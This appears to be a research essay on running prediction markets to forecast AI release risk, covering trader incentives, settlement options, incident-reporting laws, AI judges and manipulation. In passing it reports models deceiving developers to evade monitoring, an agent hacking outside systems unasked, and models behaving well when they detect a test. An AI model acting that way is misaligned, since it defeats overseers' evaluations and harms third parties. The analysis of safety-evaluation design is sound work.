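Rerunning a test loses money on average, whichever result the original test gave. Suppose the price is at 40% after an alarm, and everyone agrees there is a 5% chance that a fault in the red team's setup caused it, in which case the risk is really 10%. A colleague could rerun the test for $20,000 to find out. If the rerun confirms the alarm, the price should rise only to about 41.6%, which earns the colleague about $165. Including the chance of finding a fault, the colleague earns about $3,800 on average, before subtracting the cost of the test.

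The developer values that rerun at $500,000, since it has a 5% chance of rescuing a release worth $10 million. The market pays less than 1% of this because it rewards changes in the price, and a successful replication changes the price little. Grossman and Stiglitz identified a more general form of this problem in 1980. *ForesightFlow* (2026) summarizes their argument as showing that prices cannot be perfectly informative when information is costly. If the price already reflected everything a test could reveal, nobody would pay for the test.

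A developer that wants replications can commission them directly and leave the market to reward new findings. It could also pay for evidence inside the market, as *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes. In that design, traders may submit evidence along with a forecast, and b falls as the quality of the accumulated evidence rises. A trader's expected profit is then the usual b times relative entropy, plus the drop in b times the entropy of the trader's forecast.

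Suppose the rerun lowers b by $30,000 while the price stays at 40%. The colleague receives about $27,500 if there is an incident and $15,300 if there isn't, or about $20,200 on average. Hossain and colleagues call this kind of payment risk-free, meaning that it can never be negative. The average payment is highest when the market is most uncertain. At a price of 1%, the same drop in b would pay only about $1,700 on average, so the payment is again small for rare harms.

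Their running example, deciding which of several language models is best at a task using test questions as evidence, is close to AI safety. However, the work consists of proofs that assume traders already hold their evidence, so it leaves out the cost of gathering it. The sponsor also has to define quality. One option they mention is to give no credit to submissions that resemble earlier ones, but this would exclude the same replications that the ordinary market fails to reward.

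### Who trades first

Evaluators also choose when to trade. When two of them run independent tests for the same danger, the first to trade earns $20,000 and the second earns $15,800, so neither gains by waiting. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call such evidence substitutes, because each piece is less useful once the other is known. Their example is someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, who could check a barometer or look at the clouds. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither predicts rain well on its own, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

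Safety evidence can be complementary too. Suppose an incident requires two safeguards to fail. A monitoring system has a 20% chance of being broken, an access control has a 50% chance, and the two are independent. The market opens at 10% with b = $10,000. One evaluator knows whether the monitoring system is broken, and another knows whether the access control is.

| | Expected profit from trading first | Expected profit from trading second |
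|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who knows about the monitor | $1,865 | $2,502 |
| Evaluator who knows about the access control | $749 | $1,386 |

Each trader would rather let the other trade first. The sponsor pays $3,251 in total either way, but it may get no information for that money until shortly before trading closes.

Chen and Waggoner prove that this pattern is general. If traders' pieces of evidence are substitutes in a strong sense, where even partial disclosure by others makes a piece less valuable, every equilibrium has traders revealing what they know as soon as they can. In every equilibrium where the pieces are complements in the same strong sense, traders delay as long as possible. They still report honestly at their last opportunity, because they have no later trade to protect. A developer could therefore close the market some weeks before the release decision, leaving time to act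 on information revealed in the final trades.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues had already worked out two important cases for the LMSR. In one, the truth is fixed and each trader has a separate clue to it. They give the example of customers trying to judge whether a manufacturer used good or bad materials. A product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials are good and a 10% chance if they are bad, and each customer knows only about their own purchase. In this case, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly and immediately. Teams that run separate tests for one underlying flaw are in much the same position.

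In the other case, the traders hold independent pieces of information that together determine the outcome, as with voters who each know their own vote. The two safeguards fit this case. Honest trading is not an equilibrium, because a trader can gain by waiting or by bluffing, which means first pushing the price the wrong way. If trading can go on indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information after a finite number of trades.

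Chen and colleagues suggest discounting, so that the same trade earns less in each successive round. The price then approaches the right answer at an exponential rate. In the safeguard example, the evaluator who knows about the monitor would prefer to go first only if the later payment shrank by more than a quarter. But discounting also penalizes an evaluator whose test takes three weeks to run, so a sponsor would need to consider testing schedules when setting the rounds.

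Changing the scoring rule is less promising. Chen and Waggoner asked whether a designer can always find a rule that makes a given set of evidence substitutes, and their answer was mostly no. Real evaluations will also mix substitutes and complements. Two red teams may look for the same flaw with overlapping prompts while a third group checks a safeguard that matters only if the flaw exists.

### When the price reaches the pooled answer

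Delay is tolerable if the price eventually reflects everything the evaluators know. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that it does for a broad class of contracts called separable contracts. As trading nears its end, the price converges to the value the traders would calculate if they pooled their information. This holds in every equilibrium, even with a few large traders who bluff or wait. The proof assumes that traders are risk-neutral and have unlimited rounds to trade.

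A contract is non-separable if traders can all agree on its expected value while remaining uncertain of its real value, even though their combined information would settle it. Suppose a safety filter has two versions, and an incident will happen if and only if the developer trained the model with one and deploys it with the other. One evaluator knows which version the developer used in training, and a colleague knows which it will use in deployment. Each considers the two versions equally likely at the stage they don't know about, so both put the risk at 50%. If the price is 50 cents, neither trades, even though their combined information would show whether the incident will happen.

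This deadlock occurs only if the deployment team is equally likely to pick either version. If everyone knew that the team picks the newer version 60% of the time, the evaluator who knew the training version would put the risk at either 40% or 60%. Their trades would reveal the training version, and the colleague could then work out the answer.

This difficulty does not arise for many natural safety questions. Ostrovsky's separable class includes contracts that pay in exactly one state of the world and contracts whose value depends on the sum of the traders' signals. A contract on an incident that requires every safeguard to fail is of the first kind. A contract on an incident that happens if any safeguard fails is also separable, because it pays nothing in exactly one state. The evaluators in the safeguard example may delay, but in theory the price eventually reflects their combined information.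 The difficulty arises when a finding could be alarming or reassuring depending on what someone else has found.

Traders stuck at a wrong price can correct it by buying more information. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) extends Ostrovsky's model by letting traders pay for extra signals before each trade. In its example, a contract is worth $0, $1, $2 or $3, and two traders are stuck at $1.50. One buys a noisy signal and revises the price to $1.20. The other infers from this revision that the true value is $0, moves the price there and profits without buying a signal. The sponsor gets the right price, but the second trader's free ride reduces the first trader's incentive to pay for the signal.

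Galanis and Mikhalishchev find that whether traders buy such signals can depend sharply on cost. Above a certain cost, nobody in the example buys anything, and the market is no more accurate than an average of separate forecasts. Just below that cost, one trader starts buying, the other works out the rest, and the market's accuracy jumps to 100%. The average improves only gradually as the cost falls. This is a plain average, though, and they cite studies in which better ways of combining forecasts beat markets. Multiplying b by ten affects traders' choices in the same way as cutting the cost of every signal to a tenth. A sponsor that raises the subsidy slowly might therefore see no benefit until the subsidy passes a threshold.

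However cheap information is, a yes-or-no contract that pays in several states and fails to pay in several others can stay at the wrong price for some combinations of traders' private information. The traders may agree on a price so close to zero or one that they would earn almost nothing from further evidence. With b at $318,000 and an agreed price of half a cent, a trader who ran a perfect test would earn only about $10,000 on average, so nobody would pay $20,000 to run one, even if the consensus was wrong.

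Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that a contract paying a different amount in every state pools information regardless of who is trading, provided signals are cheap enough. A payout that rises with the severity of an incident would be closer to such a contract, but a panel would then have to measure severity as well as decide whether an incident occurred.

### Caution and small budgets

Most of these results assume that evaluators care only about average profit and can afford any trade. In the test example, moving the price from 10% to 40% after an alarm requires a deposit of about $129,000. With $50,000, the red team can raise the price only to about 23%. Reporting good news by moving the price down to 4.7% requires an even larger deposit of $240,000, and $50,000 lowers it only to about 8.5%.

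Risk aversion has a similar effect even when the money is available. Wang and Yu explain that a cautious trader acts on a distorted probability that gives more weight to outcomes in which an extra dollar would be worth more to the trader. Suppose the red team has $150,000 left after paying for the test, and its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth, a standard way to model caution. After an alarm, it believes the risk is 40% but stops buying when the price reaches about 18.5 cents. A developer with a 20% cut-off would then release the model if it treated the price as the probability.

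Duplicate evidence becomes useful again here, because a colleague who knew about the same alarm would think 18.5 cents was too low and buy, raising the price. Without such a colleague, the other evaluators can't easily tell whether the price stopped there because the evidence was weak or because the red team was cautious.

Hanson mentions that paying traders in lottery tickets for a fixed prize could, in theory, remedy risk aversion. A trader would then care only about the chance of winning the prize, so risk aversion would no longer distort the bet. The sponsor would have to give every evaluator enough tickets to trade with at the start, and may struggle to persuade a professional testing organization to accept tickets instead of a fee.

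Uncertainty about the test itself is harder to handle. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) studied ambiguity-averse traders, who dislike bets whose odds they don't know. With such traders, separable contracts may no longer pool information, and the opening price can influence the final one even though the market maker set it without any information. Their experiment supported both findings.

Suppose the red team in the example knows only that its test catches between 20% and 80% of dangerous models, so an alarm implies a risk between 18% and 47%. If it judges every trade by the worst case in that range, it will buy until the price reaches 18 cents in a market that opened at 10 cents, but sell until the price falls to 47 cents in one that opened at 60 cents. With a cut-off of 20%, the developer's choice of opening price would then determine whether it released the model.

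## What a safety contract can pay on

Every profit calculated so far assumes that somebody can eventually tell which side of a bet won, but nobody can observe whether a model was "safe to release". Safety is a probability, and a single release shows only whether an incident happened. If the red team is right that a model has a 40% chance of causing an incident, about six in ten such releases will still go well. The research questions behind a safety judgement can be even harder to settle. *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science* (Klett, 2026) gives the example of whether models are "reward seeking or fitness seeking", which no single event would decide.

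The sponsor therefore has to choose something observable that is related to safety, and the price will be a forecast of that instead.

| The contract pays if | What the price forecasts | How long traders wait | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severe incident happens within 12 months of release | Harm in real use that somebody notices | At least a year, unless an incident comes sooner | A panel that depends heavily on the developer's records |
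| A deeper evaluation finds a stated failure | Behaviour under a more expensive test | Weeks or months | The evaluation team, using criteria the sponsor fixed beforehand |
| An expert panel judges the model too risky | Expert opinion | Days or weeks | The panel |

A recorded incident is closest to what the developer cares about, but traders forgo returns on their money while they wait for the contract to settle. In the earlier test example, a red team that finds nothing wrong wants to push the price from 10 cents down to 4.7, which means buying "no incident" contracts at more than 90 cents each to gain a few cents. If the contract took a year to settle and the team could earn 5% a year elsewhere, it would stop at about 9.2 cents, and the price would reflect little of the good news. If the contract settled in six weeks, the team would continue to about 5.3 cents. The year-long wait distorts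 the price much less after an alarming finding, because the team would still push it to 38 cents when the finding justified 40. A sponsor that uses a year-long contract should pay interest on deposits.

A contract that pays on an evaluation can settle faster. One that pays on a panel's verdict could settle faster still, but traders would then be forecasting the panel's opinion, which might differ from the truth in predictable ways.

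### Incident reports required by law

Two state laws seem to offer a record of incidents. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

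Both laws set a high bar. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's, and they cover four kinds of incident:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident
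- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

An agent breaking into an outside computer system without being told to, as in the running example, would usually not qualify. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, an omission that Scott Wiener, the law's author, calls a mistake. A contract tied to SB 53 reports could have settled as "no incident" after the kind of event the sponsor wanted to forecast.

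Traders also couldn't check the settlement. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A positive total wouldn't identify the model. A total of zero would in principle settle every developer's contract, but both laws require the agencies to leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

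Another weakness is that the developer is usually the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. New York fines developers up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines are a much stronger reason to be honest than anything in a market of this size, but they don't help much when the developer can reasonably argue that an incident falls outside the definition.

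The laws may still provide useful wording. The developer could agree to give the panel a copy of any report it files, and the contract could borrow the clause about models that deceive their developer. That clause requires no injury and covers models in internal use, so the contract could pay even if the developer never released the model. The panel would still have to decide what counts as a "materially increased" risk. Copying the definition into the contract would be safer than referring to the law, since the rules are still changing. California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

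### When a warning cancels the bets

A contract on incidents after release has a more basic problem if the developer acts on the price. The market then becomes a decision market, in which the sponsor chooses what to do based on prices and cancels the bets on the options it rejects.

Suppose the developer will release the model only if the price is below 20 cents, and will refund everyone otherwise. The market opens at 10 cents with b = $10,000, and the red team's test raised an alarm, so the team believes the risk is 40%. In an ordinary market, it would push the price to 40 cents and expect to earn about $3,100. Under the refund rule, that trade stops the release and earns nothing. If the team instead stops buying at 19 cents, the release goes ahead and it expects to earn about $1,900, so it makes more money by understating a danger it has correctly identified.

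The refunds also remove most of the reward for testing. Without them, the $20,000 test was just worth running with b at $318,000. But about three-quarters of the expected profit came from alarms. If alarms lead to refunds, the red team expects to earn only about $5,100, so no sensible team would run the test.

Counting a cancelled release as an incident would make the problem worse. Anyone could force a cancellation by buying contracts until the price passed 20 cents, then collect a dollar on each one, whether or not the model was dangerous.

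The selection problem can arise even when every trader is honest. A price "given release" includes whatever traders would learn from the developer's decision to release. Suppose everyone knows that the developer will run one more private test, of the same quality as the red team's, and release the model only if the test raises no alarm. The risk today is 10%, but among models that pass the test it is 4.7%, so the contract should trade at 4.7 cents before anyone has run the test. That price is accurate, but a developer that took it as proof of safety and skipped the test would release a model with a 10% risk.

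*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives a similar example from public health. Traders may expect higher mortality if a government adopts a health measure, even when the measure works, because governments might adopt it only when mortality is already high.

### Releasing at random

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder developed the standard fix for cancelled bets. The sponsor gives every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices are, and divides the payments by the chance of the action it takes. If the price leaves a 1% chance of release, the sponsor multiplies all gains and losses by 100 when it releases the model. A trader who warns of danger then has a 1% chance that the bet is settled, but wins or loses 100 times as much if it is. These two effects cancel out on average, so traders again do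 best by reporting honestly.

The repair also removes the selection problem, as long as the developer bases its release decision only on the prices and the random draw. If the developer also consults a private test, the release is again evidence about the result.

The average cost of the subsidy doesn't change, but the sponsor and the evaluators have to set aside much more money. At a 1% chance of release, the sponsor's worst-case loss in the running example rises from $23,026 to about $2.3 million, and the deposit needed to move the price from 10 to 40 cents rises from about $4,100 to about $410,000. Few evaluators could afford that deposit, and cautious ones would be unwilling to risk it.

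The developer must also sometimes release a model that market prices indicate is dangerous. For moderate harms, this could cost little on paper. In the earlier example, where a release brings in $20 million and an incident costs $100 million, releasing at a 40% risk loses $20 million on average. Alarms occur 15% of the time, so a 1% chance of release after an alarm costs about $30,000 per model tested, compared with the test's value of about $3 million.

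The random draw seems unusable for the releases that matter most, those that could cause a catastrophe. If an incident would cost $100 billion, a 1% chance of releasing a model with a 40% risk of causing one has an expected cost of $400 million. It is also hard to imagine a regulator allowing the draw, or a developer explaining to victims that it released the model because of a random number. If traders suspect that the developer would not follow the draw, they again have no incentive to warn.

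### Betting on a deeper evaluation

The sponsor can avoid both problems by choosing an event that doesn't depend on the release. For example, the developer could pay in advance for a deeper evaluation and commit to completing it whether or not the model is released. Traders who warned correctly would then earn their full reward, and they would learn nothing about the payout from the decision to release.

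But the price would forecast the evaluation's result, which can be wrong. Suppose the deeper evaluation catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a contract that pays $1 if the model is flagged is worth 13.5 cents. It is worth 39 cents if the red team's test has raised an alarm, and 9 cents if it hasn't. A developer that knows the error rates can convert these prices back into risks.

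Errors in settlement make the same evidence move the price less, even when everyone understands those errors, so the subsidy has to be larger. For the red team to expect $20,000 from its test, b has to be about $522,000 instead of $318,000, which raises the sponsor's worst-case loss from $733,000 to just over $1 million.

These figures assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests use similar prompts, or if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, traders may correctly forecast a clean result for a dangerous model. A sponsor should therefore choose a deeper evaluation that uses different methods and has better access than the traders had.

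Even when a developer is already paying for the better test, a market is useful if the developer has to decide before the evaluation finishes, or has too many models and questions to evaluate them all. If it can wait for the result, it probably should.

In the second situation, random selection works much better than it does for releases. The sponsor could draw one question in ten for the deeper evaluation and multiply the payments on that question by ten. If an evaluation costs $500,000, the average cost is $50,000 per question. With b = $10,000 and an opening price of 13.5 cents, the sponsor's maximum trading loss on a drawn question is about $200,000. The draw has to be independent of the prices and everyone's evidence. The mathematics and the large deposits are the same as for random releases, but the worst the draw can cause here is an unnecessary test.

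### Paying traders on a later opinion

A sponsor that can't afford a decisive test may want to settle the contract on someone's informed opinion. This is harder than it looks, even if that person is completely honest.

Suppose the contract pays whatever probability a panel assigns to an incident, so an estimate of 30% pays 30 cents. The panel starts from 10% and has run one test of its own, as good as the red team's. If the panel can't see the market, a red team whose test raised an alarm will stop buying at about 15 cents. The team believes the risk is 40%, but it expects the panel's estimate to average only about 15% because the panel's test will often find nothing.

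Letting the panel see the trades creates the opposite problem. Suppose the red team's test found nothing, and b is $10,000. The team would earn about $190 on average by reporting this honestly. If it instead fakes an alarm by pushing the price to 40 cents, and the panel believes it, the panel's estimate will average about 30% and the team will earn about $1,300 on average. On a contract that paid on real incidents, the team would lose about $3,200 on average by faking the same alarm.

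Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by basing the final opinion on much more evidence than any one trader can influence. In their self-resolving market, traders arrive one at a time and each trades once. After every trade, the market has a small fixed chance of closing, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Everyone before them is paid under the usual logarithmic rule, except that the last trader's probability replaces the outcome. If the red team moves the price from 10 to 20 cents and the last trader reports 36%, the red team's 8,109 contracts pay 36 cents each, for a profit of about $1,740. Everyone who is scored is scored against the same final report, so the sponsor's loss, excluding the flat fees, is still bounded.

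The proof that honest reporting is a trader's best strategy requires enough new evidence to arrive between the trader's report and the final one. By the paper's formula, 23 further results are enough if every test is as good as the red team's. Fewer might also work, since the formula gives a sufficient number, not the minimum. But a market with only twelve evaluators is too small to rely on this guarantee. A market designed to score twelve traders on average would need 35 participants on average. Each would have only a 51% chance of being scored, so the sponsor would have to nearly double b to give them the same incentive to run a test.

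Srinivasan and colleagues also allow the sponsor to place trusted people at the end. Their condition concerns the amount of evidence, so one panel with 23 independent test results could satisfy it. But the sponsor would then have more or less paid for a deeper evaluation.

The theory also assumes conditions that safety evaluators may not meet. Traders must be rational and risk-neutral, and they must agree on a starting probability. Their evidence must be independent once the truth is known, and each trader must contribute a minimum amount of information. Two red teams that use overlapping prompts break the independence assumption, as do the two safeguards in the earlier example, where an incident requires both to fail.

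Outcomes other than honest trading are also stable. If every trader repeats the current price, nobody gains by doing anything else. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible because everyone then earns zero, less than they would by being honest. Traders could also all swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market with no outside outcome as a bubble without fundamental value. The proof partly answers this objection by showing that honest trading is stable under its assumptions. It doesn't show that real people would settle on honest trading, and Srinivasan and colleagues call experimental tests the most important next step.

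In 2019, researchers ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, and it correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that the participants thought they were in an ordinary market when they traded, so the market's accuracy is not really evidence for paying on final prices.

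Klett proposes a way to tie a market's prices to evidence without ever settling the main question. A contract on a broad idea would trade indefinitely, alongside ordinary contracts on the results of particular experiments. Scientists could trade on their own results before publishing them if they committed in advance to put the profits into options on the broad idea, in the direction the result supported. The price of the idea should then reflect where traders expect future evidence to point. The proposal is only a theoretical sketch. It depends on dealers willing to trade options on each idea, and a dozen evaluators could not support such a market.

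### Settling on submitted tests

The evidence markets of Hossain and colleagues can also settle without an outside event. In their example of choosing the best language model, traders submit test questions. Once they have submitted a set number, the market calculates the share that each model answered correctly and picks the winner by a lottery in which higher-scoring models have better odds.

The sponsor uses a lottery because traders can influence the result by withholding evidence. Someone who has bet on one model might submit only the questions it gets right. A more random lottery reduces the benefit of withholding, but it also makes the result less accurate. Suppose the market needs 100 questions to choose between two models, and one trader holds ten of them. The sponsor wants withholding those ten to change each model's chance of winning by at most 2.5 percentage points. Under the bound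 that Hossain and colleagues prove, the lottery must be so random that a model that answers all 100 questions correctly beats a rival that answers none only 62% of the time.

The price would then stay between 38 and 62 cents however strong the evidence was. With b = $10,000, moving the price from 50 cents to the correct answer would earn at most about $300, compared with $6,931 in a market that settled on the truth. Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the lottery and look at the questions directly. That is reasonable, but the sponsor is then mostly buying a set of tests, and the market price adds little.

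A developer could use the design for safety by asking whether a new model behaves better than the one it already sells and accepting test prompts as evidence, but it would have to change how the market values those prompts. One measure that Hossain and colleagues suggest divides the number of models failing a question by the number passing it, and gives no credit if they all fail. A prompt that made both models behave dangerously would therefore earn nothing, even though the developer would badly want to know about it. The share of prompts a model passes also doesn't measure the probability of an incident, because one reliable way to cause a disaster can matter more than a thousand harmless answers.

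The guarantees cover traders who withhold evidence but not traders who invent it. Hossain and colleagues rely on a language model judge to reject submissions that are irrelevant, wrong or duplicated. A trader can challenge a decision by putting up money and writing a counter-argument, and loses the money if the judge upholds its decision. Ordinary peer review wouldn't work here because reviewers may have their own bets. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is still a single point of failure. Its mistakes matter much more when the evidence decides who wins.

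### Letting an AI system decide

Measured error rates suggest caution about AI judges. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* tested three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. Each model had to work out what had happened from the same search results.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
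| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Three models voting, weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Three models debating before they answer | About 76% |
| Only questions where all three agreed with high confidence (47% of the total) | 97.87% |

Always answering "no" would have been right 59% of the time. Voting helped little because the models often made the same mistakes, and debate made results worse because confidently wrong models led others to abandon correct answers. Accuracy was above 92% on sports and financial questions but below 67% on questions about companies and cryptocurrencies. The paper also cites a Chainlink Labs test in which one AI system was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84–85% of politics and cryptocurrency questions. A question about whether an AI incident was "severe" looks more like the harder categories.

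None of the three models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so current systems probably make fewer mistakes. But even a small error rate distorts the value of contracts on rare events. If a judge is right 83.43% of the time and equally likely to err in either direction, a $1 contract on an incident with a 1% risk is worth about 17 cents instead of 1 cent. Even at 97.87% accuracy, it is worth about 3 cents, and most payouts would be mistakes.

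For a single contract on a major release, there is little reason to accept such errors, because paying a few people to examine the facts costs little compared with the stakes. AI judges are more useful for sorting through hundreds of submitted tests or small questions, with people settling those on which the models disagree. In the Kalshi test, people would still have had to settle more than half of the questions.

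## Traders who profit from a wrong price

Traders lose money on a bad forecast if the market settles correctly, but this deters only those who care about their winnings. When the price helps decide whether a model is launched, some people may be willing to lose money to move the price. Employees may have bonuses that depend on the release, and a competitor may want to delay it. Their reward comes from outside the market, unlike that of a trader who bluffs early to profit from later trades.

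### What it costs to move the price

Suppose the true risk of an incident is 20%, the price is already 20 cents and b is $10,000. A manipulator who sells until the price reaches 5 cents expects to lose $1,398, which is b times the relative entropy between 20% and 5%. The manipulator loses $13,863 if there is an incident. If there is none, which has an 80% chance, the manipulator makes about $1,700 and looks like a good forecaster.

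| The push, starting from a correct price | Expected cost | Most it can cost | Deposit needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a danger, 20 to 5 cents | $1,398 | $13,863 | $1,719 |
| Raising a false alarm, 5 to 20 cents | $939 | $1,719 | $13,863 |
| Slipping under a 20% cut-off, 23 to 18 cents | $79 | $2,451 | $629 |

Raising a false alarm costs less than correcting one, because anyone who bets on safety at these prices risks more than 80 cents per contract to win less than 20. A competitor could raise a false alarm with less than $2,000. A fixed cut-off makes the problem worse. If the developer releases the model whenever the price is below 20 cents, someone could spend an average of $79 to push the price below the cut-off from a correct warning of 23 cents.

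These costs rise in proportion to b, but the value of a launch is usually much larger. In the earlier example, a release brought in $20 million. For hiding the danger to cost an average of $200,000, or 1% of the release's value, b would have to be about $1.43 million. With an opening price of 10 cents, the sponsor could then lose $3.3 million. To deter someone who would gain the full $20 million, the sponsor would have to risk about $329 million.

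The subsidy alone can't deter people with large stakes, so the market depends on other traders to correct the price. An evaluator who knows that the risk is 20% can buy until the price returns from 5 cents to 20 cents, and expects to earn the same $1,398 that the manipulator expects to lose. Together, the two trades cost the sponsor nothing extra. A manipulator who tries again expects to lose another $1,398 and has to tie up another $13,863.

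If someone pushes the price up or down just before trading closes, other traders have no time to profit by correcting it. The sponsor can reduce this risk by closing the market at a random time or by using the average price over the last week.

Evaluators who can't tell manipulation from news are harder to help. Suppose they think the seller is equally likely to have found evidence that lowers the risk to 5% or to be manipulating the price while the risk is still 20%. They will then raise the price only to 12.5 cents.

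If the developer sponsors the market, a friendly trader who pushes the price down loses money to the market maker, and that money goes back to the developer. Together they lose nothing unless someone else corrects the price. This is another reason to have an outsider fund and run the market.

### When a manipulator improves the price

If manipulators lose money to informed traders, they could attract more informed traders. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who cares about reaching a target price as well as making trading profits. The other traders don't know the target exactly. In this model, the manipulator's average target has no effect on prices, and greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average by making informed trading more profitable.

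Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* compares manipulators to noise traders, whose trades have nothing to do with what a contract is worth. If everyone else's trades are fixed, a manipulator's trade moves the price the wrong way. But if people expect manipulation, more of them will find it worthwhile to become informed.

Without manipulation, b had to be $318,000 to make the red team's $20,000 test worth running. Suppose everyone knows that a manipulator will respond to any alarm by pushing the price back once, from 40 cents to 10. The red team can then make the same profitable trade twice, so b needs to be only about $183,000, and the manipulator in effect pays part of the subsidy.

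The red team would need about $148,000 for its two deposits, though. It would also have to be watching the market and be sure that the reversal did not reflect new evidence. A professional trading firm might manage all this, but an evaluation team that has moved on to its next model probably wouldn't.

Laboratory results depend on how much money the manipulators have and how much they could lose. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave some traders a bonus for misleading outsiders who were watching the price. These traders tried to mislead them, but the outsiders' forecasts were no less accurate. The manipulators kept their trading gains and bore their losses, and each could hope that another manipulator would pay to move the price.

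Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) removed those restraints in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Eight ordinary traders each received a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. In 16 of the 20 rounds, they faced a manipulator who knew the answer and held a third of the money in the market. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much observers invested in the wrong outcome, so trading losses didn't reduce it.

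In two comparison sessions without manipulators, the average price had correlations of 0.69 and 0.59 with the price that all the clues together would justify. With manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Unfilled offers to buy and sell still contained useful information, but an LMSR has no such offers.

The experiment deliberately put the market under difficult conditions and ran only one session of each kind. But a developer's launch team could resemble this manipulator, since it may know a lot about the model and care little about a trading loss. Its trades would also be systematic rather than random, because it has the most reason to push the price down when the evidence is bad.

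### Small pushes in 817 markets

The best field evidence comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). Rasooly and Rozzi ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a platform with an automated market maker and a play currency that users could convert into charitable donations. They randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. Every market had at least 10 traders, and the average was 27. Many of the questions were about AI.

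The pushes opened a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap would have disappeared.

| Time after the trade | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

If someone pushed a safety price from 23 cents to 18 and it recovered at this average rate, it would be about 19.3 cents after a week and 19.6 after a month. It would take about two months to rise back above the 20% cut-off, and by then the developer might have released the model.

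Markets recovered faster when people were paying attention. Within a week, markets with any trading in the day before the push had reversed 51% of the price movement, compared with 19% for the rest. Markets with more traders than the median recovered 33%, and those with fewer recovered 17%. Markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus recovered 47%, compared with 23% for the others, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so other differences between the markets may explain part of the pattern.

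Their model suggests why a small market might not correct itself. In one simulation, 11 cautious traders with widely spread beliefs reversed only about 40% of a 5-point push to the price, even though none of them changed their beliefs in response to the price. When traders took their beliefs entirely from the price, it didn't recover at all. A forecast separate from the price should therefore help a safety market. For example, the sponsor could collect each evaluator's private estimate before trading opens and publish the average.

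Traders on Manifold had little to gain from correcting these prices, since each push cost at most about $2. A $1,398 profit would attract more effort. But a follow-up in 110 markets with a currency redeemable for dollars had broadly similar results. The researchers spent an average of $15.72 per market to move prices by 4 points, and part of the effect was still visible six days later. They expect a push of the same size to last longer in a very large market, because undoing it would take more money than cautious traders want to risk.

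The experiment included few prices near zero, so it provides little evidence about markets on rare catastrophes. It also tested only single, small pushes. A determined manipulator could trade repeatedly, although a very large push might look suspicious and lose its effect sooner.

### Evaluators with a stake in the launch

The problem is more serious when the manipulator has evidence that nobody else has. In *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014) study an LMSR market where two traders take turns and only the first receives an outside payment that depends on the final price. The first trader stops trading honestly if misleading the second earns more than it loses in trading.

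Suppose the launch team has tested a safeguard. A good result means the risk is 5%, and a bad one means it is 20%. The team would gain $3,000 if the other evaluators believed the result was good, and b is $10,000. After a bad result, the team would still trade as if the risk were 5%, because doing so would cost it only $1,398. The other evaluators know this, so a price of 5 cents doesn't convince them that the result was good.

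A team with a good result can still prove it by pushing the price further, to just under 2 cents. This costs the team about $170 compared with honest trading, whereas a team hiding a bad result would lose about $3,000. The other traders can therefore believe the good news and correct the price to 5 cents. Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers stand out by getting a degree that would be costlier for workers with less ability.

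This becomes impractical when the stakes are large. If the team would gain $200,000, it would have to push the price almost to zero and deposit about $1 million to be believed. There are also equilibria in which the team trades the same way whatever it found, so the others learn nothing.

Hidden stakes are even worse. Chen and colleagues prove that some information is always lost when the other traders know only that a colleague might have a stake, and the stake is large enough. A team hiding a bad result can copy the trade of an honest evaluator with a good result, so nobody can tell them apart.

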